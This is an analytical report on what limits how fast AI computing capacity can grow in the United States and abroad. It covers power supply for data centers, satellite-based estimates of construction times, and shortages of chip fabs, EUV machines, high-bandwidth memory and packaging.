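A developer that has its generators still needs permission to run them. Under the US Clean Air Act, a turbine-only plant generally needs a major construction permit if it could emit 250 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. For most large combined-cycle and boiler plants, the threshold is 100 tons. To get the permit, the developer has to model the plant's effect on local air and use the best available pollution controls. The permitting agency has a year to decide after receiving a complete application, so the permit can take as long as delivery of a used turbine.

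Some companies have tried to avoid that wait. When xAI, now SpaceXAI, opened Colossus 1 in Memphis, it ran portable gas turbines before it had an air permit for them. Local officials accepted that turbines staying less than 364 days didn't need one. Environmental lawyers disagreed, and counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. In July 2025 the county gave the company a permit for 15. ServerNews reports that SpaceXAI also faces a possible $6.1 million fine over data center construction in Mississippi and a new legal case over gas turbines. The turbines got the Memphis site running sooner, but a rival in a stricter county might not be able to do the same.

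Gas is plentiful in the United States. A gigawatt of small turbines running all day burns about 0.2 billion cubic feet, roughly 0.2% of US daily production. Fifty one-gigawatt sites would use about 10%, which would probably raise prices. Getting the gas to the site is harder. A developer next to a large pipeline may need only a short connection, but a new interstate pipeline needs federal approval and often takes several years. Developers have therefore favored places such as West Texas, where gas is abundant and pipelines are close.

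### New and restarted nuclear plants

Nuclear plants run day and night and need no gas pipeline, but hardly any new ones can help before the 2030s. The two newest large reactors in the United States, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024. Workers started on their foundations in 2013, and the project finished about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Smaller reactors might be faster to build once companies have built several. GE Vernova's first, in Ontario, received construction approval in 2025 and has a target date of 2030.

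Restarting a closed nuclear plant is faster than building a new one. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the power from a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, first planned to reopen it in 2028 and later moved the target to 2027. Google has a similar agreement for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with a target of early 2029. On these schedules, restarts take about three to five years, but few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart. Those two and the Palisades plant in Michigan total about 2.2 GW, less than two sites the size of Colossus 2 would need.

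### Is power the main limit?

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the best-known evidence that power is limiting data-center expansion. In November 2025 he said his problem was a lack of finished buildings with power, not a lack of chips, and that he might have chips in inventory that he couldn't plug in. The turbine backlogs and the shortfall in PJM's auction fit that account.

Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks the United States can get enough power if developers are willing to pay for it, and that chips will be the tighter limit. The argument for this view rests largely on how little power costs compared with the revenue it makes possible. A 1 GW site could bring in almost $12 billion a year at the rental prices used earlier. A combined-cycle plant for it would cost $2 billion to $3 billion, or two to three months of that revenue. Even if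 the developer paid twice as much for a faster source of power, opening a few months sooner would make up the difference. Inefficient generators are affordable for the same reason. At $4 per million British thermal units, gas for 1 GW of small turbines costs about $315 million a year, less than 3% of the site's revenue.

The speed at which developers opened the largest sites also supports this view, because they couldn't have opened them so quickly if each had waited for a new large power plant. The US also has other sources of power. In February 2026 the EIA reported that developers planned to add 86 GW of generating and storage capacity that year, including 43 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries and only about 6 GW of gas. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that existing US grids could serve 76 GW of new demand if the new users gave up 0.25% of their yearly electricity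 at the busiest times.

Patel's argument is strongest for a single rich developer, who can outbid a utility for a turbine, buy used engines, or move to a site with spare grid capacity. But each of these leaves less for the next buyer. Data centers directly account for only about 20% of GE Vernova's contracted gigawatts, so they could take more, leaving less for utilities and their customers.

Whether data centers across the industry can power themselves depends on how fast demand grows. If AI's electricity demand doubled every year from the 30 GW that all chips sold through 2025 would draw, it would grow by 30 GW in 2026 and 60 GW in 2027. Meeting the 2027 increase with gas would take about a year's output from every gas turbine factory in the world. Microsoft's unused chips show that a lack of power was already holding back at least one very rich company in 2025. The sites opened since then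 suggest that companies can still buy their way around such delays, but if demand doubled every year, developers would soon run short of used engines and spare turbine production slots. Most of the new power would then have to come from solar, batteries and flexible grid connections.

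## How fast are large data centers being built?

A developer can usually build a data center sooner than it can get a new gas turbine. The largest sites take about one to two years from the start of site work to the first working chips, though xAI opened Colossus 1 in about four months by converting an old factory. A whole campus takes longer because its buildings open one after another.

These times start with the first visible construction, so they leave out the earlier search for land, permits and power. The SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the time from land purchase to delivery at more than four years in some cases.

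### From empty land to working chips

Crews first clear and level the land and pour foundations. They then build the shell, which consists of the frame, roof and walls. Next they install the power and cooling systems: transformers and switchgear, backup generators, pipes for the liquid cooling, and rows of large fans outside that release the heat. Technicians bring in the racks and connect them with network cables. Finally they test the power and cooling equipment under load, a stage called commissioning.

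A data center's shell can go up quickly, but the equipment takes much longer. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to finish a 50 MW building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius in four months. The prefabricated shell went up fast, but late deliveries added two months, and in mid-December crews were still installing chillers for the second half of the building. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, after ten or eleven months, which they still consider very fast for the industry.

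On a large campus, developers put up several similar buildings and open each one as soon as it is ready, because leaving finished buildings idle would be expensive. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a data center at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including $26 billion for servers and networking. At that rate, a 105 MW building holds about $2.7 billion of hardware, which would lose value if it sat unused while the rest of the campus was being built.

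In spring 2025, Meta began installing chips in large climate-controlled tents, with prefabricated power and cooling modules, while the concrete walls of the permanent building nearby were still curing. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a satellite study of 138 US projects due to open in 2025, found that one of these tent projects was the fastest, although Meta's 11 projects were slower on average than the industry's. The median build was five months shorter than in older planning models, and large sites took no longer than small ones. The comparison covers only projects that broke ground.

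### How Epoch AI measures build times

In *Build times for gigawatt-scale data centers can be 2 years or less* (2025), Epoch AI dates three milestones for each campus. The first is the start of construction, when satellite images show land clearing or a local permit records the start of work. The second is the start of operation, when images or documents first indicate that part of the site is running. If the main evidence is a finished roof, Epoch AI adds 150 days for fitting out the interior and installing the racks, or longer if cooling or power equipment is still missing. The third is the date when the whole campus, including its cooling, can draw 1 GW.

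Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the time from the start of construction to 1 GW at 1 to 3.6 years. The low end was xAI's projection for Colossus 2, then unfinished. The site actually took 13 to 16 months, counting from March 2025, when xAI bought the warehouse where the project began.

Epoch AI also forecast when five sites would pass 1 GW in 2026. Its later estimates allow a rough check:

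| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January | About March |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | February | Between April and mid-June |
| Fairwater, near Atlanta (Microsoft) | March, borderline | About 0.76 GW in late November |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May | About 0.81 GW in late November |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July | By early November |

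The outcomes are Epoch AI's estimates of each site's computing equipment, multiplied by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and Meta and by 1.4 for the others. These multipliers are Epoch AI's usual allowances for cooling and other overhead.

New Carlisle's two-month slip could be measurement error. For the sites that set records, Epoch AI expects its dates to be within three months of the truth 80% of the time. Free satellite images are available about every three days, but they are blurry and clouds can hide the site. Sharp images are less frequent. The power estimates are less certain. Epoch AI often bases them on the number and size of the cooling units, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Prometheus could therefore have had anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.1 GW in November. The assumption that interior work takes 150 days adds another source of error.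 If a builder finished that work in 100 days, the estimated opening date would be seven weeks late.

### Colossus 1 and Stargate Abilene

xAI reportedly opened Colossus 1 after 122 days with about 100,000 Nvidia chips. It started with a former appliance factory in Memphis, which already had a floor, walls, a roof and road access, so xAI could skip most of the work that comes before fitting out the interior. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days for the remaining work, so 122 days is fast but not wildly so.

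Power was the harder part. An existing substation beside the factory could supply only 8 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, but by September 2024 the computing equipment could draw about 139 MW. xAI brought in portable gas turbines while the local utility worked on a new substation, which was supplying 142 MW by May 2025. Finishing in 122 days depended on an empty factory, the turbines, and a county that let xAI run them before it had an air permit.

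xAI used another existing building for Colossus 2. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reported that the million-square-foot warehouse had 200 MW running six months after the purchase. This roughly matches Epoch AI's data, which show nothing running in early September 2025 and 239 MW by October 19. Other developers can copy this approach if they find a huge empty building with room outside for cooling equipment and a source of power that is quickly available.

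Stargate Abilene shows the more usual course on open land. Crusoe began construction there in June 2024, and about 3,000 people were working on the site in July 2025. The campus has eight similar buildings:

| Date | Buildings running | Computing equipment | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1 | 105 MW | 130,000 |
| December 2025 | 2 | 211 MW | 250,000 |
| May 2026 | 4 | about 420 MW | 510,000 |
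| November 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |

The first building took about 15 months, and the whole campus took about 29 months instead of the planned two years. Half the capacity arrived in the last six months. The early dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI first read a September 2025 image as showing two buildings in full operation, but in its later data it counted only one on that date.

New Carlisle has also grown in steps, from 398 MW of computing equipment in June 2025 to 1,037 MW in November 2026. Amazon is still building there, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) projects 1,925 MW in 2028.

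### The largest single sites

Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have all held the record. The estimate is based on only ten record-setting data points through May 2026. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates to allow for errors, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

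The record for power has grown more slowly than the record for compute because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI estimates that the power record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3-fold a year. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in compute by 2.3 gives about 1.4, so compute per watt at the record sites rose by roughly 40% a year. That matches the rate at which AI hardware has become more energy efficient, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

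How much compute a data center gets from each megawatt depends on the type of chip it uses as well as the chip's age. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but about 20% less compute, because Amazon uses chips of its own design there. OpenAI's planned site in New Mexico should get about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Colossus 2 does now, if Epoch AI's projections of the site's power and chips are right. A developer that can't get more power can therefore still expand its compute by replacing its chips, if it can buy new ones.

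In June 2026, Epoch AI forecast that no site would have meaningfully more compute than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, because a site big enough to surpass it sooner would already have been under construction, and Epoch AI had found none. It expected the largest site's compute to return to its earlier growth trend around the end of 2027, with about 3.5 million H100-equivalents at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and 3.7 million at Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana.

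So far the record has kept rising because SpaceXAI has kept expanding Colossus 2. The forecast put the site at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. By late November it had 1.475 million, almost exactly what the earlier trend implied for the record. Epoch AI projects that the site's power will rise by only about another quarter, in 2027. If its compute stayed at the November level until October 2027, the record would then be a little over a third of what the trend implies.

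### Projects that slip

In February 2026 the data firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data center projects due that year could be delayed. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* reported that up to 11 GW of the capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 had also run late. Sightline still expected the capacity added in 2026 to exceed the record set in 2025.

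News outlets turned a later version of the estimate into a claim that half of the US data centers due in 2026 faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that this claim is badly wrong. They find that the two largest cloud companies alone have more capacity under construction in the United States than the roughly 5 GW Sightline counted for the whole country. They also think most of the projects where construction had not started never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus with 300 MW to open that year, but satellite images showed no physical progress.

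As further evidence, they note that SemiAnalysis's own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months for sites large cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites other companies build and lease out. SemiAnalysis sells this forecast. Its stability suggests that delays weren't surprising the firm's analysts, but developers could still have been missing their own target dates.

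SynMax's figures support both sides to some extent. Developers first claimed that nearly 600 US projects, totaling more than 30 GW, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax thought about 200 projects, totaling 10 GW, were likely to open that year, so most of the missing capacity was in projects that had made little progress. But SynMax also found that nearly 40% of the US projects due in 2026 were running more than three months late, including sites for Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction sites*.

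Despite the delays, the five large sites in the forecast table above grew from about 1.5 GW of computing equipment at the end of 2025 to 4.4 GW by late November 2026. Some sites still fell behind forecasts. In June, Epoch AI had expected Prometheus to reach a million H100-equivalents by October 1, but it had 770,000 in late November. Epoch AI had also expected Cedar Rapids to open with nearly a million by mid-November, but that site was not yet among the five largest.

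OpenAI's New Mexico campus may be years late. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it expected to deliver it in the first half of 2027. The developers had applied to build two separate gas plants, each just below the 250-ton pollution threshold for a major air permit. State regulators received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less, but they still needed a new gas pipeline. The state land office refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and in May federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis now expect the first power in 2029. However, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected in September that the site would have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028.

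Local opposition has led to many proposed bans on new data centers. By April 2026, at least 12 states had bills for a temporary ban, and at least four Indiana counties, none of which had data centers, had adopted one. Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 MW there. Large companies usually hold land in several places, so when they expect to lose a vote, they often withdraw and apply somewhere else. This delays one site but doesn't stop the rest of their expansion.

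A shortage of workers is harder to avoid by building elsewhere. Industry executives blamed delays on a lack of electricians, pipe fitters and other skilled workers, according to Random Chaos' *Satellite imagery shows 40% of US AI data centers will miss 2026*, a summary of an Ars Technica article. Developers at Abilene have paid high wages and housed workers near the site. A rich company can attract electricians this way, but many leave other projects to come, and training new ones takes years. Factory-built power and cooling modules reduce the skilled work needed on site.

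Some data-center projects stop for lack of tenants. Crusoe failed to win Google or other customers for a campus in Wyoming, as Collins (2026) reported in *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan to build a Wyoming data center*.

### What outsiders can see

Rivals and governments can usually see a large data center long before it opens. Cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation help distinguish the site from a warehouse. Epoch AI's researchers read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, then searched images of the county and found buildings that matched Amazon's data centers in Indiana.

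Images can also expose false progress reports. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Khazna had planned to open the site by September 2025 but later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

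When a data center is built on open land, outsiders can see land clearing a year or more before the building may start operating, and a finished roof about five months before. Converting an existing building, as with Colossus 1, gives less warning because the first visible signs may be the cooling and power equipment.

Satellites can't see the chips inside a data center. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI compute, argued in 2024 that this limits how much the images can reveal about computing power. Cooling equipment allows only rough estimates of power capacity. For Colossus 1, these ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, when its planned capacity was 300 MW. Amazon's standard buildings can each hold tens of thousands of AI chips but have no obvious outside cooling. Images also don't show which company is renting the chips.

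Epoch AI's data covered an estimated 26% of the world's AI compute in March 2026 and 44% in September. On December 3, Epoch AI estimated the share at 46%, with a 90% chance that the true figure was between 30% and 79%. The range is wide partly because Epoch AI has to estimate both the compute at the sites it knows about and the world total, which it estimates from chip sales.

The rest is probably mostly in smaller or older sites. Epoch AI concentrates on sites that opened in 2024 or later and will eventually have at least 100 MW of computing equipment, though it accepts smaller ones outside the United States. It has prioritized the largest sites and thinks it has missed few of them, but it may have overlooked a large one abroad, where permits can be harder to find and, in China, substations are often inside buildings. Epoch AI has still studied Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia,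 and estimates that it has 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

Small sites could still add up to a lot of hidden compute. Measured by power, a hundred 50 MW sites would have four times as much computing equipment as Colossus 2. They would be less convenient for a huge training run, since developers seldom train a model across several campuses, but they could run many copies of a finished model.

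## How long does it take to make more AI chips?

The data centers that opened in 2025 and 2026 got their chips from fabs that already existed. A fab with spare capacity can turn an order into finished AI chips in roughly four to seven months. A fab that has floor space but needs more machines takes about two years to increase output. A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output.

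The leading fabs have almost no spare capacity in late 2026, so the total supply of chips grows only as fast as manufacturers add machines and open fabs.

### From bare wafer to finished chip

A fab makes the logic, the part of an AI chip that does the calculations, on a silicon wafer about 30 centimeters across. Machines deposit thin films on the wafer, print patterns on them with light, and etch away the unwanted material. They repeat this until the wafer holds dozens of processors. A leading-edge wafer goes through more than a thousand steps and usually spends about three months in the fab. Saws or lasers then cut it into pieces called dies.

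The dies then go to a packaging plant, where CoWoS connects the logic and memory through an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very fine wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between the logic and memory. After testing, the finished chip goes to a server maker.

In a study of chip components, Epoch AI assumes that the logic is made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. If the 16 weeks start when the wafer enters the fab, making a chip takes about four months. But Epoch AI estimates wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, which comes in after the wafers leave the fab. If the 16 weeks start when the wafer leaves the fab, the total is closer to seven months.

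High-bandwidth memory can take half a year to make, so manufacturers have to start it at about the same time as the logic chips. A fab can rush a few wafers by moving them to the front of the line at every machine, but this delays all the others.

### Adding machines to an existing fab

Chipmaking machines have to stand in a clean room, where the air has almost no dust and the floor barely vibrates. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), reports that TSMC is short of clean-room space and so cannot quickly increase production on its 3-nanometer process, which most new AI chips use. In March 2026, the article forecast that TSMC would fall short of demand for the next two years.

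If a fab does have space, the lithography machines, which print the patterns, are usually the slowest items to get. The most advanced ones have typically taken 12 to 18 months to arrive. Workers then have to install them, adjust them and run test wafers. TSMC plans to start volume production at its second Arizona fab about nine months after the arrival of the first machines. Adding that to the delivery time gives a total of about two years.

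Manufacturers can add capacity faster than that if they ordered machines in advance or can move some from another process. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Capacity May Hit 180K Wafers by 2026* (2026) describes a report that TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan would grow from 120,000–130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to about 180,000 a year later. That would be an increase of around 40% before any of the new 3-nanometer fabs open.

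Some of the increase comes from converting machines that had been making 5-nanometer chips. This reduces 5-nanometer capacity, which AI companies also need because Nvidia's Blackwell chips use a version of that process. TSMC also shifts some manufacturing steps to other fabs and runs its lines harder. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to exceed the rated capacity of its 3-nanometer lines in the second half of 2026, so running them even harder would add little output.

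The growth in 3-nanometer output is also unusual for TSMC. The company's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, according to a report on its October earnings call (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Most of the capacity it adds now is for its most advanced processes.

### Building a new fab

The usual estimate is that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, as TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). During the ramp, engineers add machines and raise the yield, the share of chips that work. On that estimate, a fab that TSMC started in December 2026 would reach full output between late 2029 and late 2031.

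In July, Wei gave a longer figure of five to seven years in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). That includes the time to develop a new manufacturing process, in this case A14, which TSMC plans to bring into volume production in 2028. The shorter estimate applies to a company that already has a working process to install. A newcomer would have to develop or license one.

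The figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that a 3-nanometer wafer yields about 14 of Google's TPUv7 chips. A fab processing 20,000 wafers a month could make about 3.3 million of these chips a year if it made nothing else and had enough memory and packaging. They would provide as much compute as about 7.6 million H100s, or about five times the compute at Colossus 2.

TSMC gave its latest schedule for new 3-nanometer fabs on October 15, 2026, according to a Chinese transcript published by 张, in *台积电法说会*:

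| New 3-nanometer fab | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second Arizona fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Another fab in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second fab in Kumamoto, Japan | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan fab on the same call, 15 to 20 months before its planned start, which is shorter than Wei's two to three years. TSMC may have begun preparing before the announcement, and it already has a large group of fabs in Tainan with trained staff and suppliers nearby.

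### Taiwan, the United States and Japan compared

In a 2021 study of fabs built between 1990 and 2020, John VerWey of Georgetown University found that the average time from the start of construction to production was 736 days in the United States, 654 in Taiwan and 584 in Japan. Those averages include many fabs that were simpler than today's. TSMC's own recent projects show a wider gap:

| Fab | Construction began | Machines began arriving | Volume production | Years from construction to production |
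|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tainan, first 5-nanometer fab | January 2018 | Early 2019 | Second quarter of 2020 | 2.3 |
| Arizona, first (4-nanometer) | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.6 |
| Arizona, second (3-nanometer) | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) | 4.7 |
| Kumamoto, first (older processes) | April 2022 | Late 2023 | December 2024 | 2.7 |
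| Kumamoto, second (3-nanometer) | October 2025 | Not announced | 2028 (planned) | 2.2–3.2 |

Permits and planning come before these dates. TSMC announced the first Arizona fab in May 2020, 11 months before construction began. The first Kumamoto fab took only five months from announcement to construction. Full output comes well after the start of production. The first Arizona fab was still ramping up in July 2026, more than six years after TSMC announced it (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*).

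Machines began arriving at the first Arizona fab about 20 months after construction started, once the building was up, but production took nearly two more years to begin. TSMC blamed a shortage of workers with the skills to install the equipment. Wei has also said that building in Arizona took at least twice as long as in Taiwan, partly because so many steps needed permits. In Kumamoto, crews worked around the clock, and the Japanese government paid a large part of the cost. That fab also uses older processes, so it is a poor guide to how quickly Japan can open a 3-nanometer one.

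Some of the differences come from business decisions. TSMC builds sooner where customers want chips sooner, and Wei told analysts in July that the Arizona schedule depended mostly on the market and customer demand. The 4.7 years for the second Arizona fab therefore don't show how fast TSMC could have built it.

In January 2026, TSMC moved the start of production at that fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan. In October it narrowed the target to the third quarter of 2027. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gave the same quarter in December. The faster schedule makes up only part of an earlier delay, because when construction started in 2022, TSMC had planned to begin production in 2026.

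The next fabs in Arizona should show whether TSMC has become faster there. It broke ground on the third in April 2025 and plans to move in machines in September 2027. If production follows nine months later, as planned at the second fab, the third will have taken a little over three years. In January 2026 TSMC applied for a permit for a fourth, and by July it was preparing the site. On December 4 it broke ground on a fifth, which has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). At the third fab's pace, the fifth would start production in early 2030.

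### Why every leading fab depends on ASML

The finest patterns on a leading-edge chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes machines that print with it. Inside each machine, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. The hot tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, and mirrors focus it onto the wafer. The light has to travel through a vacuum because air would absorb it.

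A 3-nanometer wafer needs about 20 separate EUV exposures. If a machine averages 100 exposures an hour after allowing for maintenance, it would make 72,000 a month, enough for 3,600 wafers. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month would then need about six EUV machines, and it would need more of them to increase its output of 3-nanometer chips, no matter how many other tools it had.

ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. By the same arithmetic, a year's sales could support about 170,000 more wafers a month, nearly as much as TSMC's entire 3-nanometer capacity in Taiwan. But TSMC needs many of the machines for its newer 2-nanometer process, and Intel, Samsung and the memory makers buy them too. ASML's output therefore allows chip production to grow considerably but limits how much all these companies can expand at once.

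News reports often count EUV machines together with older types. Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that ASML sold 113 new lithography systems in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of more than 400 a year, but most of ASML's machines use longer wavelengths than EUV, so its EUV output is lower.

ASML had planned to raise its capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028, according to *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026). Together, these increases would bring capacity to 1.69 times the 2026 level. In October 2026, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that this would still not fully meet demand in either year. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reported that the company was looking for ways to expand further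 and had started building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September.

ASML can increase its output only if its specialist suppliers expand too, because more assembly space doesn't help without more parts. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, which need extremely smooth surfaces, and Trumpf makes the laser.

A new customer ordering in late 2026 would therefore probably wait longer than the usual 12 to 18 months. Some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030 (Shilov, 2026, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*). The wait could easily exceed two years unless ASML gave the new customer priority or another buyer gave up its place.

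TSMC is in a better position because it plans its purchases with suppliers well in advance. In July it said it expected no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, acknowledged that equipment was in short supply but kept the company's spending plans unchanged. The shortage of ASML's machines may therefore limit new competitors' growth more than TSMC's.

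### How the tightest input changed

Epoch AI's component study estimates how much of the world's supply of logic, memory and packaging goes into AI chips. It covers Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest AI chip designers. Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each company sold and adds Nvidia's and AMD's inventories, because those also use up components. It then calculates the components needed from the size of each die, the amount of memory and the expected yield.

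The last step is to divide those requirements by the world's supply. Epoch AI shifts the supply figures to match the production delays, so that chips shipped in January count against wafers made the previous autumn. Because companies publish few of the underlying numbers, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible values. The results for chips made in 2025 were:

| Component | World supply | Share used by the four designers |
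|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (3- to 5-nanometer) | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | About 12% |
| High-bandwidth memory | About $31.6 billion | Over 90% |
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | Over 90% |

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chips in 2025. An AI chip designer that needed more logic wafers could outbid the phone and PC makers who used most of them, but there were few other customers to outbid for packaging or memory. Even if AI chips' true share of logic wafers were double the estimate, it would be only 24%.

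AI companies would buy nearly all the high-bandwidth memory even if it were plentiful, because few other products use it, so their high share doesn't prove a shortage. Better evidence is that all three memory makers had effectively sold out and customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even its EUV machines, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

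Packaging was the tightest input in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. By then, the four designers' share of CoWoS had fallen to about 80–85%. Packaging lines are easier to add than leading-edge logic because their wiring is much coarser and needs no EUV machines.

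Memory became the main limit during 2025. The four designers' share of the memory supply rose sharply in the first quarter, partly because US export controls had cut off Chinese buyers and partly because the newest chips needed much more memory. By the second half of the year, the four were using almost all of it.

The supply of logic chips has since become much tighter because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to the 3-nanometer process. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI products will use just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 12%, which covers more manufacturing processes and leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. At 86%, AI companies would have few other customers left to outbid, so further growth would depend on new capacity.

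The shortage hasn't simply moved from one component to the next. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought packaging was becoming less of a problem. In July, Wei said packaging supply was so tight that it was limiting customers' growth, and he welcomed competition from other packaging suppliers. TSMC plans its packaging capacity to match its expected wafer output, so it may have little to spare when it makes more wafers than expected. Intel and specialist packaging companies can do some of the packaging.

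### What the memory shortage means for finished chips

If L, M and P are the available amounts of logic, memory and packaging, and each chip needs amounts l, m and p, the number of finished chips is at most

N = min(L/l, M/m, P/p)

If there are enough processors for 10 million chips but enough memory for only 7 million, designers can finish 7 million, and the other 3 million processors have to wait for memory. Designers could put less memory on each chip, but the chips would then be worse at running large models.

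Chip designers have mostly put more memory in each new processor. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, and its later B300 has 288, so the same supply of memory is enough for only about half as many B300s. Each B300 can do a little over twice as many 8-bit operations per second, so each gigabyte still supports about the same amount of compute. Newer processors don't get around a memory shortage if the memory they need grows as fast as their computing power.

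The shortage is also expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and that high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. By the end of 2025, this memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from about half at the start of 2024.

Memory makers can switch some production from ordinary memory to high-bandwidth memory, but they lose a lot of output. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times the wafer area per bit, according to Chiam and colleagues, and the newest generation, HBM4, takes nearly four times. Ordinary memory has also become so expensive that it can be just as profitable as high-bandwidth memory, which gives manufacturers less reason to switch.

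Memory makers also compete for logic wafers. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory sits on a base die that manages the flow of data, and TSMC now makes some of these dies on its 3-nanometer process. A shortage of 3-nanometer wafers can therefore delay both the memory and the processor.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. Under plans announced by early 2026, relief would arrive gradually:

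| New memory plant | Planned milestone |
|---|---|
| SK Hynix, Yongin, South Korea | First clean room opens in early 2027 |
| Micron, Idaho | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Samsung, fifth Pyeongtaek plant, South Korea | Starts operating in 2028 |
| Micron, New York | First output around 2030 |

After a new memory plant opens, its owner still has to install the remaining machines, raise the yield and get chip designers to approve the finished stacks. SK Hynix broke ground at Yongin in February 2025, so even its first clean room there will have taken about two years. The new plants will also make ordinary memory, and their owners can decide later how much space to give each kind.

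### How much capacity TSMC is willing to build

TSMC's caution helped cause the logic shortage. The AI boom began in late 2022, but TSMC's yearly investment didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, as Chiam and colleagues point out. If TSMC had started a fab in early 2023, it could have been producing chips by 2026. Like turbine makers, chipmakers have to judge demand years in advance and risk being left with expensive factories if it falls.

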